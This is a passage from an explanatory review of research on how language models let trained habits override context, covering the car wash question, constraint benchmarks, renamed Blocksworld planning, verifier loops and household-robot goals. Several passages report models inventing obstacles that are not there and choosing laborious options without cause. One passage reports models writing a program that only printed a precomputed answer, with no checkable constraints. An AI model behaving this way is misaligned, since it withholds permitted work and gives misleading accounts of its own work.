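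The study counted any probability as a "commitment", even 50%, so the word overstates what it measured. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the models' answers were therefore close to 50%, which is roughly correct for such prices. The effect was also concentrated in three of the twelve models, while four never answered whatever the panel showed. The models could recognise the problem if they first had to classify whether the outcome was knowable. They then called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases.

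Training also reduced the failure. After fine-tuning on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, a 3-billion-parameter model declined all of the original unpredictable questions. The improvement lasted only while the response format allowed the model to reason. Under a rigid format, a model from one run of a variant training recipe answered all 48 unpredictable questions it received, giving a probability for each.

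## The car wash question

In the tests with false documents, the context stated the fact that conflicted with the model's memory, but a question that spread online in February 2026 leaves the decisive fact unstated. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a user of the social network Mastodon, who put it to four leading models and found that all four recommended walking.

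Walking fails as a plan because the car must be at the car wash before it can be washed. The person can walk there, but the car stays at home. Driving works at any distance. This precondition isn't in the question, so the reader has to supply it from general knowledge. Walking would work if the car were already there, but then the option to drive would make little sense.

Some models described walking as if it would also bring the car. In raw results published by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, the older model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would "allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". This is a planning hallucination, since walking does not move the car.

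Wunderlich tested the question more systematically for Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. The models had no system prompt and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give their reasoning. On a single pass, 42 of the 53 said walk, according to *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, which the test's author posted as felix089. Of the 11 that said drive, only five did so in all ten repeat trials. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model were wrong every time. Some readers objected that people would fail too, so the author also collected human answers. The same post reports that most models did worse than the people.

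### What the distance and the goal contribute

Li and colleagues varied the distance and the goal separately, because one question with one distance cannot show why a model says "walk". They published a first version of their paper in March 2026 and later revised it heavily, adding a new set of questions that they tested on models in July. Several of the original claims look weaker in the revision.

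For the first experiment they ran open models on their own machines and read off the probability of each answer word:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, the six models in the first version (4 to 32 billion parameters) preferred walking under all six wordings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model added in the revision, preferred driving under all six.

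The researchers then altered either the distance phrase or the goal phrase and measured how far the score moved. They blanked the phrase out, replaced it with something vaguer ("not far from my home", "take care of something"), or replaced it with something that implied the opposite ("100km away from my home", "buy a coffee"). In the first version of the paper, they reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal, but that range comes from the third method alone. For the same six models, the ratio was 1.3 to 37 with blanks and 1.2 to 19 with vaguer phrases. The two changes in the third method are also hard to compare, because one makes the distance a thousand times longer while the other only swaps one errand for another. In the revision, Li and colleagues treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

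In a second experiment, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash across 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The scores for both errands followed similar S-shaped curves, falling from "walk" towards "drive" as the distance grew, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. A model that applied the precondition would have preferred driving to the car wash at every distance.

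The goal still shifted the average score towards driving in all seven models. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for the coffee shop and 2.4 for the car wash, which correspond to odds of about 450 to 1 and 11 to 1 respectively in favour of walking. The car wash goal cut the odds about fortyfold, but walking remained the more likely answer. The odds formula produces this pattern when the prior is extreme and the evidence has a limited effect. The first version's description of the distance habit as approximately independent of context was therefore too strong.

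The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first, so these scores probably make them look worse than they are in use. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away, and it seems unlikely to give this advice if it can reason first.

### Other habits and other requirements

To test whether the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 questions. Each question has a tempting answer of one of four kinds, which are the option that is nearer, faster or cheaper, or the one whose name sounds right. Each question also has an unstated requirement of one of five types. One question asks for the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and lists carrying it alone as an option.

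The researchers asked each of 14 models every question ten times. One of these models, Qwen3-32B, judged all 70,000 answers, including its own. The table shows the average share of correct answers on the 142 basic questions that contain a constraint.

| Requirement | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
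| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unfit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |

Models struggle most with questions that require an object to be present. *BrainBench* (2026), a separate test, has a category for questions in which a short distance distracts from the need to bring an object. Eight models averaged 40.0% on this category, compared with 75.8% on questions with a false premise.

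Under strict scoring, a model gets credit for a question only if all ten answers are correct. The first version's headline result was that no model exceeded 75% by this measure, with scores from 49.6% for Qwen3-32B to 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those scores also cover 141 questions rewritten without the constraint, along with other variants. On the 142 basic questions, strict scores ranged from 44.4% to 84.5% and averaged 69.3%, while the average for individual answers was 84.2%. The models usually answered correctly, but not consistently.

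Accuracy also fell as the tempting cue got stronger. The researchers wrote 19 scenarios, each with three cue strengths. Accuracy was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one, such as a car wash 50 metres from the door. In the first version, the researchers had found no steady trend and had taken this as a sign that models simply fail to identify the requirement. The matched comparison fits better with the explanation that habit competes with the requirement.

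A small hint also seemed to help a lot. Strict accuracy was 59.2% on questions that left the requirement implicit and 74.5% on questions with a hint. For the car wash question, the hint only said that the car would be washed "at the car wash". Li and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it. However, the hinted and unhinted groups probably differed in more than the hint, because the same models scored 69.2% on the basic questions, which also leave the requirement implicit.

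### When walking is the right answer

A model could score well on these questions by always choosing the more laborious option. Li and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the questions to remove the constraint. In one rewrite, the person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is fine. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites under strict scoring, and the average fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Llama 4 Scout dropped from 66.9% to 28.4%. Some of the correct answers to the original questions must therefore have come from a tendency to choose the more laborious option rather than from reasoning about the precondition.

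The rewrites were an imperfect control. They differed from the originals by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers later audited met their standard for a minimal change. Human annotators also disagreed with the automatic judge most often on these questions.

For the revision, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit to one fact reverses the right choice. The two versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words, and at least four out of five human raters had to prefer the intended answer for each version. Ten models answered every version seven times, choosing between two options so a simple program could score the answers.

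| Model | Constraint present | Presence questions only | Constraint removed | Scenarios right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 96% | 88.3% | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 85% | 87.9% | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 100% | 83.3% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 81.6% | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 96% | 80.8% | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 69% | 77.4% | 71 |
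| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 48% | 76.3% | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 60% | 75.1% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 47% | 69.4% | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 28% | 60.6% | 41 |

The last column counts a scenario if the model's most common answer was right both times. All ten models did worse with the constraint removed, meaning they acted on a constraint that was no longer there more often than they missed a real one. The finding about caution therefore holds under the better test. The human raters also did worse without the constraint, with 96.5% choosing the intended answer when it was present and 90.2% when it was absent. Their scores are inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

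When the constraint was present, failures were concentrated in the 16 presence scenarios. GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of its answers right in those scenarios and made no errors in the other four families. This looks like a weakness specific to tasks where an object has to be brought along, and two of the ten models didn't show it.

### Asking for the preconditions first

If a model overlooks a precondition, an obvious remedy is to ask it to list the preconditions before answering. Li and colleagues tried this with three models on the 500 questions. In the first version, counting individual answers, Llama 4 Scout gained 9 points, GPT-5.4 gained 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change.

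The revision splits the results by type of question, using strict scoring. GPT-5.4 improved by 10.6 points on questions with a constraint and by 12.1 on questions without one. Llama improved overall, but only because its score rose by 29.8 points on questions without a constraint. Its score fell by 9.9 points on questions with a constraint, which were the ones the prompt was meant to fix.

On CORE-100, the researchers measured whether prompts made four models better at telling the two versions of a scenario apart. Prompting the models to list preconditions changed this ability by between −4.4 and +2.7 points, none of them statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across 12 such tests, covering three kinds of prompt, the only significant gain was 4.1 points, for DeepSeek R1 when it first broke the goal into steps. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most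 salient resource or place was missing. It made R1 choose the laborious option 31 points more often when no constraint required it, evidently by leading the model to find obstacles that weren't there.

Studies that test only questions with a hidden problem can't detect this drawback. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that encourage calculation. Telling a model to check feasibility before answering raised the scores of both models they tried it on, and worked better than demanding an explicit verdict on feasibility. But every request is impossible, so a model that refused more often for any reason would also have scored higher.

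### Frequency as the source of the habit

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a theory of where such habits come from. They use the car wash as an illustration and test the theory with a set of questions called TrapQA. In their account, a model picks out a key, a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of task it faces, and then retrieves the matching task. "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" suggests checking whether the errand can succeed. For a prompt z, the probability of an answer y is a sum over all pairs of key k and task t:

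P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Let π(k, t) be how often a key and task occur together in the training text. Write y_s for the shortcut answer, here "walk", and y* for the correct one. Under the theory's assumptions, the odds of the shortcut are at least roughly

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

The first bracket compares how common the two paths are in training, and the second compares how firmly each path leads to its answer. If the training text links short distances with walking far more often than it links car washes with bringing a car, the model follows the shortcut.

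The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two paths. In the odds formula, this gives the evidence a weight of zero, so the prior alone determines the odds. Hu and colleagues present this as the simplest case. In a more general version, the prompt can shift the odds by a limited factor, and the shortcut remains more likely if its advantage in training is larger than that factor. The fortyfold shift in Qwen3.5-27B fits the general version and rules out the simple one for that model.

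The first part of TrapQA has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One description, for example, fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Given only the two names, models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning) of cases. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both fact questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those. More thinking reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but did not improve Gemini's.

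The theory attributes such errors to frequency in the models' training text, which Hu and colleagues did not measure and nobody outside the companies can count. As a rough substitute, they tested the effect of the scientists' fame, measured by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia pages. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For Claude with little thinking, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. This counts against a simple preference for familiar names. Hu and colleagues suggest that the relevant frequency is that of a particular link, such as a scientist with a prize. That would reconcile this result with the theory, but it remains untested.

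The second part consists of 500 everyday choices, on which error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one question, a mechanic is waiting to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to drive the mower over or walk there without it. Hu and colleagues describe the constraints as stated in the prompt, but they also discarded questions that made the constraint too explicit. Readers of the mower question learn what the mechanic will do but have to work out that the mower must be there.

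### A missing inference

The car wash question is often a poor example of a model ignoring what it has read, because there is no written rule to ignore. CORE-100 tests this directly with a version of each scenario that adds a clause stating the requirement, for instance that a couch is far too heavy to carry. With this clause, all ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout rose from 80% to 97%. A control clause of matching length and grammar changed accuracy by at most about two points, so it was the content of the added clause that improved accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt for the scientist questions contained both profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

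When the prompt states the requirement, these models nearly always respect it, much as they nearly always followed a bare false sentence in the document tests. The answer "walk" is better described as a failure to infer an unstated requirement when there is a strong habit of recommending walking for short distances. That habit and the knowledge that a car wash needs a car both come from training, so one part of what the model learned overrides another. The error also resembles a search failure, because following the plan one step further, to the person arriving without a car, would expose it.

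Models sometimes fail in this way even after making the right inference. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the model, noted that the request was impossible but went along with it anyway. The researchers took such answers from four models and asked again, either pointing out the problem or asking only about the physical fact. Over 90% then became correct refusals. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the task had suppressed knowledge the models had. But the original answers had already mentioned the problem, so the recovery shows little about answers that never did.

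The newest models in that study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, avoided the trap in only 54.8% and 45.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote the requests to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Later models may do better.

The original question is now a poor test of whether a model can overcome the habit, because a model trained after February 2026 may have read the question along with its solution. One reader of the 53-model results posted a reply from Google's search assistant that identified the "Car Wash Test" by name and described it as viral. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated Opper poll of 35 models, 22 still said walk and 12 said drive. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 said drive and explained that the car had to be there, but this was a single answer. The perfect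 scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 16 presence scenarios are better evidence, since the researchers wrote new scenarios and checked them against versions without the constraint.

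## Blocksworld with the words changed

The car wash question doesn't state the rule that decides the answer, so a model may get it wrong only because it didn't think of that rule. In Blocksworld, a long-standing puzzle in automated planning, the prompt states the rules and describes the starting position in full. Researchers can also rename all the actions and facts without changing the puzzle. A model that plans from the stated rules should then do about as well as before, while one that relies on what it learned about blocks and tables should do worse.

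### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty |
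| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

Suppose blocks A and C are on the table, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The shortest plan has four steps:

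1. Unstack B from C. B is on C, B is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is applicable. Now C is clear.
2. Put down B. The hand is empty again.
3. Pick up C, which is clear and on the table.
4. Stack C on A. The hand holds C and A is clear, so C ends up on A.

Starting with step 3 would violate a precondition, because C is not clear while B sits on it. Putting B on A instead of on the table would block the place where C has to go.

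The "Mystery" version replaces each name with an unrelated English word. It changes "x is clear" to "Province x", "x is on the table" to "Planet x", "the hand is empty" to "Harmony", "the hand holds x" to "Pain x", and "x is on y" to "x Craves y". The actions pick up, put down, stack and unstack become Attack, Succumb, Overcome and Feast. The goal is now "C Craves A", and the plan is to Feast B from C, Succumb B, Attack C, and Overcome C from A. Attack C requires Province C, Planet C and Harmony. All three hold by then because Feast made Province C true, Succumb restored Harmony, and Planet C was true from the start.

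In general, let ρ be a one-to-one replacement of names and γ the transition function of the plain puzzle. The renamed puzzle has a transition function γ′ that satisfies

γ′(ρ(s), ρ(a)) = ρ(γ(s, a))

for every state s and applicable action a. Applying this at each step shows that a renamed plan is valid exactly when the plain plan is. Both puzzles therefore have equally long solutions and equally many of them.

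### From GPT-4 to o1

Drew McDermott introduced renamed puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked from the rules alone. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University applied the idea to language models in *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest solution to each takes 2 to 16 steps. The model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, and writes a plan. An external verifier, VAL, then checks each action, so a persuasive but invalid plan gets no credit.

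Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the plain puzzle, the Mystery version, and a version with random strings of letters and digits as names, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. A week after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, the same group tested them in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The group added further results in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the percentage of the 600 problems solved.

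| Model | Plain names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked example | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one worked example | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no worked example | 62.7 | 0.8 | not reported |
| o1-mini, no worked example | 56.7 | 19.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-preview, no worked example | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

GPT-4 solved 210 problems in the plain version and one in the Mystery version. The prompts differed in format as well as names, since the plain prompt describes the rules in ordinary prose while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action requires and changes. But a large gap remained when both versions used PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, with GPT-4 solving 106 plain problems and 3 Mystery ones. A worked example that tracked the state after every action raised the Mystery score to 54 of 600, or 9%.

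Renaming explains only part of GPT-4's poor record, since it failed about two thirds of the plain problems too. The researchers checked those plans again under looser rules, in which actions had no preconditions and never made a fact false. About 39% still did not reach the goal, which means they lacked necessary actions and had not just overlooked that a block was covered. Of 50 people who each received one plain problem, 39 found a valid plan.

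o1-preview showed the same pattern at a higher level. On 200 problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, its score fell from 94% to 52% when random strings replaced the names. It also had trouble that had nothing to do with names. On 110 larger plain problems, with solutions of at least 20 steps, it managed 23.6%, which looks like a search failure.

When the researchers made 100 plain problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal, o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. With random strings, it identified 16 and wrote a full plan for 79. One of its justifications, as Valmeekam and colleagues describe, was that block A was on block C because A was on B and B was on C. People often use "on top of" that way, but in Blocksworld "on" means directly on. The model had used the everyday meaning instead of the puzzle's. An ordinary-language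 prompt leaves some room for that reading, so the researchers switched the unsolvable problems to PDDL to exclude it.

### How much of the gap remains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, and gave each model one attempt per task without tools. They then repeated the test after replacing all action, fact and object names with random strings. They used VAL to check every plan.

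| System | Solved with plain names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 | none |

The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 14 tasks, about 4 percentage points, and some of it may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random strings (39 of 45) than with plain names (35).

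Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. In its reasoning it often recognised the puzzle under the new names, for example by noticing that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group, which suggests that its success did not depend on recognising the puzzle.

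Weaker models still solve far fewer problems when the names are changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing more of the names at each stage. It solved 67.5% with plain names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. The drop from 27 solved problems to 16 comes from a small sample, and the confidence intervals for plain names and fully replaced names overlap slightly. With names replaced, the model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. It never declined to answer, so the additional failures were plans it presented as solutions.

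### Retrieved plans or useful names

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that any success the models had at planning probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names change. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, call this "approximate retrieval", in which familiar words lead the model to produce something close to a plan it has seen.

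Some of the best support for this view comes from an experiment in which the researchers told GPT-4 what every Mystery word meant in terms of blocks, and suggested that it translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 scored 10%, compared with about 35% on the plain version. The scores should have been close if unfamiliar names had been the only obstacle. GPT-4 could solve some plain problems and was good at translating, but it could not reliably combine the two.

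The opposing view is that meaningful names are a legitimate aid. Anyone who reads "the block is on the table" knows, without working it out from a list of effects, that the block cannot also be in the hand. That knowledge comes from the prior and agrees with the rules of plain Blocksworld, so using it is correct by Bayes' rule. A person planning with actions called "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" would probably also take longer and make more mistakes, because they would have to check the rules at every step. None of these experiments measured this. The 50 participants saw only plain problems, so a drop in a model's score cannot be compared with a human one.

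If a model that can reason at length retrieves whole plans, more reasoning should not help much once the familiar names are gone. If names only save effort, the model should take longer but still solve most of the problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 fit the first prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the second. o1-preview falls between them. It averaged 40 seconds on plain problems, 83 on Mystery problems and 111 on problems with random strings, and its accuracy fell sharply when the words were changed. Current models also write valid plans of more than 200 steps for newly generated tasks, which is hard to explain if they retrieve complete plans. They may still retrieve a general method. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from scratch.

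### Misleading names and meaningless ones

Neither view does much to show whether the prior overrides the context. An override can occur only when the prior conflicts with the stated rules. In the odds formula, plain names supply prior odds that favour the right plan, while random strings supply odds close to even because they give no clue to what an action does. Only misleading names can set the prior against the evidence, so a fall in accuracy with random strings shows that the model has lost a helpful prior. In the parcel case, one test for an override was to replace the familiar courier with an invented service, which should improve the plan if habit had spoiled it. In Blocksworld, removing the familiar names made the plans worse, so the habits attached to those names had been useful.

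GPT-4 with a worked example, o1-mini and o1-preview all did better with the Mystery names, which Valmeekam and colleagues call deceptive, than with random strings. This suggests that wrong meanings do no additional harm. If the usual meaning of "attack" had misled these models, random strings should have been easier.

The comparison has several weaknesses. For o1, the researchers changed the format of the prompt along with the names. The Mystery names had been public for about two years, so o1 may have been trained on them, which is partly why the researchers made the new random version. Long strings are also hard to copy without a mistake. The Mystery names are only mildly misleading, since nobody has a firm belief about attacks that conflicts with the rule that Attack needs Province, Planet and Harmony. A sharper test would swap "stack" and "unstack", so that each word suggested the opposite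 of its stated effect. Some later test sets make the distinction even less clear. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), for example, uses a Mystery version in which a replacement word may be either vague or deceptive.

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky report a result closer to training overriding the prompt. They trained a language model on planning problems and then gave it a renamed Blocksworld that it had never seen. None of its plans was valid or even executable. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the original Blocksworld, which did not exist in the renamed puzzle. On an optimistic reading, the model had recognised the old puzzle under its new names, but it still used actions it had learned instead of the permitted ones in its context. This habit may well come from the planning training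 rather than from pre-training. In their 2023 experiments, mostly on models without such training, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models used only the actions listed in the prompt.

### Checking plans outside the model

Whatever causes a bad plan, an external verifier can reject it. Kambhampati and colleagues build on this in a design they call LLM-Modulo, which works as a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
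2. A set of critics tests the plan. In Blocksworld, the critic can be VAL.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the system writes it into a new prompt, for example that C is not clear when the plan tries to pick it up.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until every critic accepts one or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

Every plan that leaves the loop is valid, provided the critics have the right rules. This property, called soundness, does not depend on the model, but the chance of finding a plan does. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, n attempts would include a valid plan with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is zero if the model never proposes a valid plan, even with a perfect verifier.

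Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop with GPT-4 on problems it had previously failed, 50 from each of three domains, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of the plain Blocksworld problems (after 3.7 rounds on average), 35 of the delivery problems, and 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. VAL's feedback was just as precise on Mystery Blocksworld, but GPT-4 could rarely use it to produce a better plan.

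Starting from GPT-4's plans reduced the search needed by LPG, a program that repairs a flawed plan step by step, but only when the problems used the plain names. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from nothing and 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plan. On the delivery problems, the average fell from 77.5 steps to 51.3. In the Mystery version, starting from GPT-4's plan took 16.1 steps, slightly more than starting from nothing.

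Evidence from that period suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for the verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 got worse at graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, when it criticised its own solutions. It failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Reasoning models may be better critics, but they do not guarantee correctness either. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore also put o1 in the loop with the verifier, and report that this improved its results further.

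Other researchers use the verifier during training. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) had a model write out the state before and after each action, used VAL to check each transition, and trained the model further on that feedback. They report valid plans for up to 94% of problems in standard domains. The trained model can still be wrong, so an application that needs a guarantee still has to run the verifier on the final plan.

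A loop of this kind needs complete rules. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applies LLM-Modulo to travel planning and other planning and scheduling tasks, which are designed to contain all the information a workable plan requires. A shop's folder of notes may lack some of that information.

### Translating the problem for a solver

A system can also have the language model translate the problem into a formal language and leave the planning to a solver, a program that searches for solutions systematically. In Blocksworld, Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems under all three sets of names, in a fraction of a second each. The meaning of a word like "attack" does not affect a solver's search, and the search does not become more error-prone after twenty steps.

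Translation ought to be easier than solving, because the length of a correct translation grows roughly in step with the length of the problem, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, using 100 problems from each of four sets, which covered calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. Six models either answered directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or for the Z3 solver. If the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

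For the four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5), translating did worse than solving directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set. For the two non-reasoning models, it did worse in 4 of 8. Translation also did worse on problems with more constraints. In 10 of the 12 combinations examined for this effect, the Python approach succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest.

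The researchers read 80 of the translations and found that most errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time, or 9:16 where the problem gave 9:18. The solver could not detect these errors. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also often worked out an answer themselves during translation, and sometimes wrote a program that only printed that answer and contained no constraints for a reader to check.

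This is strong evidence that translation is not always better, but it has limits. The tasks require a model to fit times and places together, unlike Blocksworld-style puzzles, in which each action changes what is possible next. The prompts were deliberately minimal, and a system built for one type of problem might translate it more reliably. In the Python condition, the model also had to write the search procedure, so that condition did not test translation alone.

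### A wrong rule, solved correctly

A solver can return a planning hallucination that a verifier certifies as valid. In the parcel case, the shop's note rules out Thursday collections. Suppose the model translates "book a collection" as an action with the precondition "today is a weekday", because that is how couriers usually work. Thursday is a weekday, so the solver returns a one-step plan, and a verifier that uses the same rules confirms it. The parcel is not collected, even though both programs worked correctly.

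The solver's guarantee applies to γ̂, the transition function that the model wrote. The plan works in the shop only if γ̂ matches the real γ for every action in the plan, in the state where the agent takes it. A missing precondition is as harmful as a wrong one. If the model leaves out that the car must be at the car wash, a solver that finds the lowest-cost plan will return one that has the agent walk.

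It is not known how often the prior causes such errors. Amonkar and colleagues did not determine what caused the wrong constraints, and confusing 9:16 with 9:18 looks more like a copying error than a habit from training. Researchers could separate the causes by giving a model a familiar puzzle with one unusual rule, such as a hand that can hold two blocks, and checking whether its translation contains the stated rule or the usual one.

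Automatic repair does not necessarily help. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the PDDL, a planner solves it, VAL checks the result, and 21 small repair programs, many of them prompted language models, correct whatever fails. Some of these programs compare the PDDL with the original description, but the loop stops as soon as VAL accepts a plan under the current PDDL, so a wrong rule that still permits a plan can survive. Repair could even introduce the error. If a correct translation allows no plan, perhaps because it omits the trip to the depot, a repair that drops the Thursday restriction will let the planner find a plan that VAL accepts.

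The check therefore has to compare the formal rules with something the model did not write. An agent can test the rules by acting, as systems that learn a world model from interaction do, but the shop may lose a day if a test fails. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a person review the rules once, after which the solver can reuse them. The shop owner would need to read one line, "today is a weekday", and add "except Thursday".

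## Household robots sent for objects that are not there

A planner needs a goal as well as rules, and in many robot systems a language model writes the goal from the user's instruction. The instruction "put the knives in the dishwasher" assumes there is a dishwasher. If the home doesn't have one, the robot should say so. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *HEAL* that the robot might instead put the knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall. They tested how often models include absent objects in the goals they write when the instruction does not match the room.

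### From an instruction to a symbolic goal

The model receives a task as text, such as "Turn on washing machine", and a list of the objects in the scene, each with its current state and the states it can take. The model then writes the goal in Linear Temporal Logic, a formal notation for conditions that a system must satisfy over time. A goal can require an object to be in a state, as in (washing machine, on), or two objects to be in a relation, as in (soap, inside, washing machine). The study does not include the next step, in which other software would turn the goal into actions for a robot to carry out.

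The object hallucination rate is

C_O = (mentioned objects that are not in the scene) / (all mentioned objects)

If the goal mentions clothes, soap and a washing machine, and the scene has no washing machine, the rate is 1/3. The rate would be lower if the goal also mentioned other objects that are in the scene, so the researchers also report P_O, the share of known-absent objects that the output mentions. If the washing machine is the only object known to be absent, P_O is 100%.

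### Four kinds of mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues started with prompts from an existing benchmark and altered them in four ways, which gave 2,574 test prompts:

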